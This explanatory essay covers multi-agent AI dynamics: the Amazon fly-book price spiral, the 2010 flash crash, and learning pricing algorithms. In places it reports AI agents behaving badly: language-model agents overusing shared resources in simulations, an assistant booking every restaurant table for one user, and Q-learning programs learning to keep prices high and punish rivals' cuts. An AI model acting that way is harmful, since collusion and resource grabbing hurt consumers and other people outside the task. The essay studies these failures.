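# Designing AI systems for the social dynamics of interacting machines and people

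## Why systems that work well alone can fail together

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act in a shared environment and respond to one another, often with people among them. Examples include trading algorithms on a stock exchange, self-driving cars at a junction, and language models that split a programming job between them. Engineers usually build and test each program by itself. Researchers study the social dynamics that emerge when the programs interact. The group may develop useful habits, but it may also keep prices high, block its own work or drive a market down, even though every program does what its maker intended. Much of the vocabulary for these outcomes comes from game theory, and some has come more recently from sociology, because people behave differently when machines join a group.

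### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print reference work from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen kept watching and found that once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. On 18 April the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93.

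If bordeebook's price is P, profnath moves to 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.268 × P. Each round therefore raises the price by almost 27%, and n rounds multiply it by 1.268ⁿ. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after ten rounds, about $125,000 after thirty and about $23.4 million after fifty-two. The observed prices fit this closely. Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) put bordeebook's first recorded price at $2,198,177.95, and ten rounds from there give $23.7 million. According to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), Eisen watched the page for ten days, from 8 to 18 April.

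Each rule makes sense for the seller who uses it. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Bordeebook's rule looks odder, since it guarantees the higher price. Eisen's preferred guess was that bordeebook did not own the book, hoped its many good customer ratings would persuade some buyers to pay extra, and needed a margin to buy the rival's copy if an order came in. This remains a guess, because neither seller answered CNN's questions. If the rival's price stays at $50, profnath's rule gives $49.92 and bordeebook's gives $63.53, and neither price changes again. But when the two rules respond to each other, each round multiplies the prices by the product of the two factors, which appears in neither seller's program. Because that product is above 1, prices climb without limit. Had both sellers used the undercutting rule, the product would have been 0.9966,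 and the price would have fallen towards zero, halving about every 200 rounds.

One can still fault the sellers for leaving out a safeguard. Eisen noted that the programs had no "sanity check", and Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software, told CNN that a ceiling and a floor on the price would have prevented the episode, and called their absence "a very basic mistake". A ceiling would stop the runaway but would not produce a sensible price, because two rules whose multipliers have a product above 1 would raise the price to the ceiling and keep it there. Somebody eventually noticed the problem, but that did not help much. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, but by the following Monday the new book stood at $976.98, and Eisen thought the climb had begun again.

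### Agents, equilibria and two kinds of problem

An *agent* here is a program that observes, decides and acts on its own within some environment. The two pricing programs were agents of the simplest kind. A *language-model agent* is an agent whose decisions come from a large language model that can use tools and send messages. *Human–machine interaction* here means people and autonomous agents responding to each other, rather than people operating a tool. *Machine–machine interaction* means agents responding to other agents, whether or not people are present. *Emergent behaviour* is a pattern in the group that nobody designed any member to produce and that testing one member alone does not reveal. The book's $23.7 million price is a clear example, because testing either pricing rule against a fixed price would not have revealed it.

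Game theory describes such encounters by listing the choices available to each participant and what each combination of choices is worth to each of them. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is not necessarily good, and there can be more than one.

A *coordination problem* is a situation where participants do well only if their choices fit together. The usual example is drivers choosing which side of the road to drive on. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to driver A and the second is the payoff to driver B.

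| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both drivers to keep left, and another for both to keep right. A *convention* is one of several equally good ways of acting that each member of a group follows because the others do. In a third, worse equilibrium, each driver picks a side by tossing a coin. Neither driver can do better by choosing differently while the other tosses a coin, but they clash half the time.

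*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) demonstrates this problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model. One copy was trained further on a US rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both. A pair without the extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the pair with it failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the failure rate is weak evidence about real traffic. But the comparison shows that teaching each model its own country's correct rule made the pair worse at clearing a path.

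A coordination problem is easy to solve if the drivers can talk. One announces a side and the other follows, because neither has a reason to lie or deviate. Coordination is hard when the agents have no time or channel to talk, or do not realise that they have something to agree on.

Talking helps less in a *social dilemma*, where each participant gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Two boats fishing the same lake can face this problem.

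| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fishes heavily** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by fishing heavily whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B fishes lightly, 1 instead of 0 if B fishes heavily), and the same holds for B. Heavy fishing by both is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would earn more in the top left cell, where both fish lightly. Promising to fish lightly doesn't change these payoffs, but a fine, a quota, or the prospect of later retaliation can. Repeated interaction can also make things worse. Hammond and colleagues describe how agents that see one member overuse a resource often increase their own use in response, which speeds up the collapse. They cite GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models managed a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced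 of the 15 models tested sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases. Those models are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but the incentive to overuse a shared resource remains.

In a more everyday example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can find a table.

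### Why learning makes partners unpredictable

The booksellers' rules never changed, so Eisen could predict the next price to the fifth digit. A *learning agent* changes its behaviour with experience. It tries actions and repeats the ones that bring good results. This works if the same action keeps having the same effect. When the environment contains other learning agents, the effects change because those agents are also adjusting their behaviour, partly in response to what the first agent has learned. Each agent's experience therefore describes how the others used to behave.

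Suppose each driver in the road example follows a simple learning rule and keeps to the side that the other driver used last time. If the other driver always uses the same side, this rule succeeds after one meeting. But if both drivers follow the rule and start on opposite sides, with A on the left and B on the right, both switch, and they next meet with A on the right and B on the left. Then both switch again, and so on forever. A little randomness ends the cycle. If each driver switches with probability one half after a failure, the chance that exactly one of them switches is also one half, so on average they match after two further meetings.

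Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, call the result a "constantly shifting environment" and describe it as a loop. An agent's next internal state depends on what it observes of the world and what it receives from other agents. What it receives depends on the current internal states of all the agents, including its own. Each agent therefore learns from the others and affects what they learn. This means an agent often cannot tell whose action caused a good or bad result, a problem Hammond and colleagues discuss as credit assignment. It may then reinforce the wrong habit.

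Most earlier research on groups of learning agents used programs that started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal about social life from its training text, and it adapts within a conversation by responding to what it has just read, without any change to its parameters. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that a group's behaviour depends on both the models' prior dispositions and the situation, and that researchers must study how the two combine. Testing one model in one conversation can reveal at most its dispositions, so it is not enough to predict how a group will behave.

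### What changes when machines join a human group

Groups that mix people and machines raise a further difficulty, because people treat programs differently from how they treat each other. In 2024 Tsvetkova, Yasseri, Pescetelli and Werner proposed a framework that separates three kinds of difference between a mixed group and a purely human one. First-order differences come from how the machines behave. They react faster than people, they do not tire, and many of them do not return favours or give way to social pressure. Second-order differences come from how people act towards machines. Third-order differences arise among the people, who treat each other differently because machines are present.

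Experiments provide evidence for the second and third kinds. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated social dilemma against either a human or a bot. The experimenters told some players the truth about their partner and lied to others, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what players believed the partner was. Players cooperated more with bots than with humans, but this difference disappeared when they knew they were facing a bot, even though the bot's strategy was the same. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that this might happen more widely because people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate yet feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

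Their example of the third kind is a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues. Pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control and repeatedly had to make way for each other, with or without automatic help in braking and steering. The help changed how each driver responded when the other gave way. A researcher who measured only how well the drivers did the immediate task would have missed this change.

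The framework then sorts social life into five situations, and machines can do good or harm in each.

In *competition*, participants gain at each other's expense. Trading algorithms generally lower the cost of trading and reduce small price errors, but many of them react the same way to the same news. In such *correlated behaviour*, many agents make the same choice at once because they share a model, data or rules. This can worsen a fall in prices, as it did in the flash crash of 2010. *Coordination* and *cooperation* correspond roughly to the two tables above. Bots that act with some randomness can help a group leave a poor arrangement, and bots that always cooperate can weaken a cycle of retaliation.

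*Contagion* is the spread of opinions, moods or behaviour through a network. A machine's influence on any one person is a poor predictor of its influence on the whole network. In simulations of how beliefs spread, weakly persuasive bots spread their message further than pushy ones because they did not drive away their followers and their followers' friends. *Collective decision-making* covers groups that combine individual judgements. Crowds judge better when their members are independent or diverse, and a machine can add a kind of diversity that people lack. For example, professional Go players took up new strategies after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared in 2016. But the benefit can fade. In experiments where people solved a problem one after another, an algorithm's unusual solution helped those who came right after it but then disappeared, because people preferred to copy people.

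From this material the framework draws four recommendations for designers, which the cases in later sections put to the test:

1. Design machines specifically for each kind of interaction, with people or with other machines, and train them separately for each. Bargaining programs that learned from human-only markets may adapt badly to mixed ones, and driverless cars that learned from human driving may jam when they meet each other.
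2. Adopt a hierarchy of behavioural rules and conventions to guide how machines deal with people and with each other, set in the context of how people deal with people. The model is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which not harming humans ranks above obeying them, and obeying them ranks above self-preservation.
3. Pay attention to local culture. A self-driving car should take account of local driving habits, and a household assistant of local attitudes to domestic help.
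4. Borrow from complex systems that adapt well: build in negative feedback, modularity and hierarchical organisation, and add agents that make the network more diverse.

*Negative feedback* pushes a system back harder the further it drifts from normal, whereas a ceiling only limits how far it can drift. Suppose that bordeebook had set the book's price halfway between 1.270589 times the rival's price and a reference price of $100, perhaps based on past sales. Each round would multiply the old price by about 0.634 and add $50. The price would settle near $137 from any starting point, including $23 million. *Modularity* means dividing a system into parts with few links between them, so that a failure in one part does not spread to the rest.

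The recommendations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from simple programs, few of which used sophisticated machine learning. The recommendations can also conflict. The two driving models failed together because of the local customs they had learned. Diversity helps protect a market from everyone buying or selling at once, but drivers all need to keep to the same side of the road. A designer has to know which situation the agents are in before choosing between variety and uniformity, and the same agents may be in several situations at once.

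### Three ways to fail and seven things that make failure likelier

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether others want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. *Conflict*, defined broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some without being worse for others, including wars, lawsuits and the overfished lake. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues identify seven overlapping factors that can lead to these failures, and do not claim that the list is complete. Private information can lead agents to deceive each other or fail to reach bargains (information asymmetries). A small change in one agent or link can transform a whole network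 (network effects). Training and market competition can favour agents with bad dispositions (selection pressures), and agents that adapt to each other can produce runaway feedback (destabilising dynamics). Agents may be unable to make believable promises (commitment and trust). A group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has (emergent agency), and it can be attacked in ways that a single system cannot (multi-agent security).

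The distinction between the three failures matters most for predictions about more capable agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives differ from what society wants, and a more capable agent pursues its objectives more effectively. Making each agent loyal to its owner does not remove the problem, because two perfectly loyal agents whose owners both want the fish are still in the situation shown in the second table. The booksellers' spiral belongs mainly under destabilising dynamics, where Hammond and colleagues also place the 2010 flash crash, with network effects as a second factor.

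## Trading algorithms and the flash crash of 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. As with the book about flies, programs that reacted to each other's output drove the price, but this loop ran in seconds and passed through thousands of accounts. The main official report, published on 30 September 2010, is by staff of the SEC, which regulates US stock trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

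### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), through an *order book*, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A market is *liquid* when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Much of the E-mini's liquidity came from *high-frequency traders*, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little at any moment.

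At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed the company was Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size by the company, using methods that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

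The program sold quickly because trading volume was unusually high. In *The Flash Crash*, a study of all E-mini accounts, which the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that just under 100 contracts traded per second on the three preceding days. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in two hours and twenty minutes. But between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. volume was ten times its average, according to CFTC figures published by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

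High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap E-mini while selling the shares in the index, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:41 p.m. the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, and because there were few other buyers, they sold largely to one another. The SEC and CFTC staff found that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program treated this high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

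By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The E-mini stood at 1,056 points, 9.18% below the previous close according to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010). An automatic safeguard at CME then stopped trading for five seconds. It is triggered when a cascade of stop orders (standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would push the price outside a fixed range, in this case six index points either way. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon rose, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

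The program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., and it sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the market was recovering. This is strong evidence that the sale alone does not explain the crash, because the same rule did much less damage once buyers had returned.

Individual shares recovered later than the futures. CME Group describes how Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in each of them, starting with Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 p.m., but orders then went to other exchanges that may have had even fewer buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders.

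### Two loops

The events fit two loops that fed each other:

- *The volume loop:* the program sells → intermediaries resell to one another → volume rises → the program sells faster.
- *The price loop:* the price falls → buyers withdraw → the order book thins → the next sale moves the price further.

A small calculation shows how reselling can make the volume loop grow out of control. Suppose that the number of people who want to keep a contract is fixed, that other traders account for 10,000 contracts a minute, and that intermediaries resell each of the program's contracts k times before somebody keeps it. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + k to the volume, and the program sells 9% of each minute's total volume in the next minute. With no reselling, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract they settle at about 1,960, and with ten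 at 90,000. With eleven, each contract sold leads the program to sell 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 more in the next minute, so its sales grow without limit.

Selling in proportion to volume is sensible on most days, because high volume usually means that many people want to trade. The rule fails when the volume consists of traders reselling the program's own contracts to one another.

### What the high-frequency traders did

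Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They gave the label "High Frequency Traders" to the 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little. On the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts made up about a third of the trading volume. They then compared how these accounts' holdings moved with prices, second by second, before and during the crash.

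On ordinary days, the fast accounts bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, over a few seconds. Slower market makers did the opposite within the same second. During the fall, the market makers' pattern changed, but the study found little evidence that the fast accounts' pattern did. The fast accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. Over the same minutes, long-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. No rule required intermediaries to absorb that gap, and they could not have done so without exceeding their usual limits.

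The fast traders neither panicked nor changed their methods, which could be taken to clear them of blame. But shortly before the pause, their usual methods required them to sell about 2,000 contracts quickly, and the price dropped further. In a draft of May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. Both readings fit the data, but the second matters more for a designer because a habit that did no visible harm in a deep market did harm in a thin one. Watching these programs on ordinary days would therefore have given no warning. The study covers only completed trades, not orders that traders cancelled, and it measures how holdings and prices moved together without establishing which caused which.

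### The dispute over causes

Waddell & Reed replied that its sale was only about 1% of the day's volume and that the market would normally absorb it, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The figure is roughly right, but a day's volume is a poor comparison for a sale completed in 20 minutes. The 75,000 contracts sold were more than 12 times the 6,000 that intermediaries were willing to hold.

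Others doubted that the program sold aggressively at all. The market data firm Nanex argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were offers of this kind and half were orders to sell immediately at the best available price. They also suggested that the link between the E-mini and the fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have removed the arbitrageurs as buyers.

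A third explanation is *spoofing*, placing orders that one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with using a program to place large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, on 6 May and other days. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may have made the order book look more weighted towards selling and scared off some buyers. But by the authorities' account he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so spoofing is at most a contributing cause.

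On the day the agencies' findings came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) also points to bad economic news from Europe and to liquidity that was already drying up. His view seems right. The sale set off the fall, but the market was already fragile, and various traders would have had to act differently for the fall to stay small.

### Which link each safeguard cuts

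| Safeguard | What it does | Link it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops all trading after a large fall | Falling price → buyers withdraw |
| Price band for a single share | Blocks trades far from the recent price | Thin order book → extreme price |
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects orders that are too large or too far from the market price | Rising volume → faster selling |
| Kill switch | Cancels a program's orders and blocks new ones | Any link that runs through that program |
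| Required testing | Exposes a program to a stressed market before use | The faulty rule, before it trades |
| Frequent batch auctions | Let orders collect and trade together at one price | Fear of faster rivals → thin order book |

A circuit breaker gives people time to notice that a price is too low and return to buy. The CME pause did this in five seconds. The regulators' advisory committee judged that it had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The US market-wide breaker did not trigger on 6 May because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has been enough to stop trading for 15 minutes. Breakers can also backfire when traders expect them to trigger. In January 2016, China introduced one that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before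 trading stopped, and the authorities suspended the breaker within the week.

US exchanges now use shared price bands to address what happened to Procter & Gamble and Accenture. Each band is set around a share's average price over the last five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share pauses on every exchange. The common rule matters because in 2010 one exchange slowed trading while the others carried on.

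Pre-trade limits would have acted on the selling program itself. The advisory committee's options included maximum order sizes, and price or volume limits for brokers who use an algorithm to execute a large order (ForexLive, 2010). A minimum price would have stopped the program partway through the fall in prices. A limit on the size of each order would have had less effect, because the program sold in many small pieces. A kill switch only works if someone decides to use it, and on 6 May that person would have had 13 minutes to notice the program, which was following its users' instructions exactly.

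Testing has a similar weakness. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to test their algorithms, including under stressed conditions. But replaying recorded prices cannot reproduce the volume loop, because the traders in the recording do not respond to the program's sales. A test that reproduces it needs simulated traders that buy, reach the limit of what they will hold, and resell.

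### Why a batch auction removes the race for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, instead blame exchanges' practice of processing orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When public news changes the value of a share, whoever reacts first can trade at the old price.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of an index fund at $100.00, and a jump in the E-mini makes them worth $100.10 each. The market maker needs 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cancel the offer, and one rival needs 199 to send an order to buy. The rival's order arrives first and earns the rival $100 (1,000 × $0.10). If the rival had been two microseconds slower, it would have earned nothing, so it has reason to pay a lot for those two microseconds.

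Suppose the exchange instead collected orders and traded only every tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds. Both messages would almost always arrive before the next auction, so the market maker would withdraw the offer before anyone traded. The rival would win only if the auction fell in the one microsecond between the two messages. If news arrives at random moments, the chance of that is 1 in 100,000, and the rival's expected gain drops from $100 to a tenth of a cent.

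Even a market maker that fails to cancel its quote loses little, because several fast traders will have seen the same jump and their orders all enter the same auction. If each wants the 1,000 shares, they outbid each other until the price is close to $100.10, and most of the gain goes to the market maker. Traders no longer profit from being faster than each other, so they have to offer a better price.

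The race for speed is expensive. In 2010 a company finished a cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, that cut the round trip for a message from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Budish and colleagues found that price gaps between the E-mini and the fund tracking the same index typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit per unit traded hardly changed. Investment in speed therefore did not eliminate the profit from these gaps, which they estimated at around $75 million a year for this one pair of securities. The data from Kirilenko and colleagues are consistent with such a race. The fast accounts made about 34% of aggressive purchases in general, but 58% of the last hundred contracts before the offer price rose and only 15% of the first hundred after it.

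In Budish and colleagues' model, ordinary investors pay for the speed race because market makers, expecting to lose to faster rivals, widen the gap between their buying and selling prices and offer smaller amounts. Batch auctions should therefore deepen the order book and make small flash crashes less likely. The five-second pause in 2010 ended in an auction of this kind. But batch auctions would not have fixed the selling program, which ignored price and would have kept selling in one auction after another. The stability benefit is a model's prediction, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the race itself.

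### On ordinary days

Algorithmic trading can also benefit markets, and none of this shows that they would be better off without it. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied what happened after the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its quotes in 2003, which made algorithmic trading easier. They found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. Because the exchange made the change for its own reasons, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of shares with much and little automated trading.

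Experiments in laboratory markets have found similar results, with some exceptions. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which trading algorithms brought prices closer to an asset's true value, and in which people traded more rationally because algorithms were present. Some of the gain may have come at the human traders' expense. Algorithms that bid at random did not improve the market, and those designed to mislead made it worse. The benefit therefore depends on what the algorithms do, and an average over ordinary days is a poor guide to the rare day when many of them stop buying at once.

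### Traders that share a model

In 2010 the programs came from many firms and followed different rules, but regulators now worry about firms that rely on the same few AI models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had raised the same concern in November 2024 and also warned that many firms depended on a few suppliers. Neither body had an example of shared AI models causing a crash.

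Correlated behaviour of this kind differs from *herding*, in which each trader copies what others have just done. Herding can involve both machines and people. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an online cryptocurrency market in which human traders followed a bot's purchases and bought more.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve tested language models for herding. They repeated classic laboratory experiments in which each trader gets private information about an asset's value and also sees what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than human participants had. However, when they were explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

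The result is reassuring about copying but is much weaker evidence about shared models, because each trader in the experiment had private information, which gave copies of one model a reason to act differently. When news is public, every copy reads the same words, and all of them may sell without observing each other. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market in which language models traded as value investors, trend followers or market makers. They kept to the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. He points out that prompts can therefore produce correlated behaviour that affects market stability. Different instructions may protect a market even when traders share a model, but only if firms actually write different ones, and no firm can see what its competitors have written.

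## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message, just as traders who share a model can all sell at once without agreeing to. In this *tacit collusion*, each seller avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to cut their prices in response. Competition authorities have mostly tolerated this, partly because people find it hard to do. Software may make it easier, since a program can check rivals' prices constantly and respond at once. The programs in this section learn for themselves what to charge, unlike the two fixed rules that drove up the price of the fly book.

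### Two sellers and the profit gain

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two learning programs set prices again and again. Their products are similar but not identical, and each unit costs its seller 1. In every period both programs choose a price at the same time, and seller 1 then sells to this share of the potential customers:

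q₁ = E₁ / (E₁ + E₂ + 1), where E₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) and E₂ = exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 measures how different the products are. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither. A lower price attracts customers from the rival and people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

Two prices serve as yardsticks. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium would be for both to charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both figures for this market, as 1.473 and 1.925. Calvano and colleagues place a result between the two yardsticks with the *profit gain*:

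profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 when the sellers earn no more than they would under competition, and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. The table applies the demand formula to a market of 100 potential customers where both sellers charge the same price.

| Common price | Units each sells | Profit each earns | Profit gain |
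|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 0.71 |
| 1.80 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 0.91 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.7 | 1 |

A price of 1.70 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices but brings in 71% of the extra profit that sellers would earn at the monopoly price. Sellers can therefore get most of the gain from collusion without charging the monopoly price.

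### How each program learns

Both programs use *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error that dates from 1989. Each keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of a situation and a price. The situation, or state, consists of the two prices charged in the previous period, and the program remembers nothing else. There are 15 possible prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. After each period, the program updates one cell:

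new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the profit it will earn, now and later, if it charges price a in state s.
- π is the profit it has just earned.
- s′ is the new state, made up of the two prices just charged, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in that row, taken over every price a′ it could charge next.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. At 0 the program cares only about the present.
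- α, the learning rate, is the weight on the latest experience relative to the old estimate.

Suppose a cell holds 600, the program earns 32.7, and the highest estimate in the next row is 620. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the cell becomes 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32.7 + 0.95 × 620), or about 603. The program's estimate for that price rises slightly, and the other 3,374 cells stay the same.

Each program sometimes chooses a price at random, because if it always chose the price that looked best, it would never learn about the others. The probability of a random choice in period t is exp(−βt), where β sets how fast experimentation fades. In the case that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the program still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any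 row for 100,000 periods.

Nobody told the programs how demand worked, and they could not communicate with each other. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%, and was 85% in the case just described.

### How a price cut is punished and then forgiven

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both programs continue with the strategies they had learned.

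If a session has settled at a price of 1.78, each seller earns 32.3 per 100 potential customers. If one seller then drops to 1.60, which is close to the most profitable one-off cut, it earns 35.5 and the other earns 22.5. In the next period, the other program cuts its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. The first program, once it sets its own price again, charges slightly more. If both charge 1.54, each earns about 25.0, so the seller that cut first gains 3.2 from the cut and loses about 7.3 in the next period alone. Across all sessions, more than 95% of such cuts lost money once the later periods were counted.

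The price war usually ends within five to seven periods, with prices back at their old level. Prices fall and recover because a cut moves both programs to a different row of their tables, where the highest estimate belongs to a low price. Both then charge low prices, which moves them to another row, where the highest estimate belongs to a somewhat higher price, and this continues until the old prices return. In 92% of sessions, every one of the 225 rows eventually led back to the usual prices. The programs never learned the harshest strategy in the textbooks, in which a single cut ends cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues explain that each program makes random cuts throughout its training, so a pair using that strategy would soon be stuck at low prices.

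After a small price cut, both programs set prices even lower than the cut price in the next period. That makes sense as punishment but not as a simple return to their usual prices.

Prices also fell when punishment could not work. With the discount factor δ at 0.35, future losses hardly counted and the profit gain fell to 16%, up to 12 percentage points of which could come from the coarse price grid. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot detect undercutting, also earned only modest gains.

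The result held under most changes to the market. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers, 56% with four, 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and over 77% when the products were identical. Random entry and exit by a competitor was the most disruptive change, reducing the gain to below 60% and making many price cuts profitable. But Calvano and colleagues changed one thing at a time, and a real market has all these complications at once.

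### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations that adopted pricing software. The companies did not reveal which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They compared margins, the difference between the price of petrol and its cost, before and after adoption. According to Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted the software too, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. The rise was gradual, over about two years.

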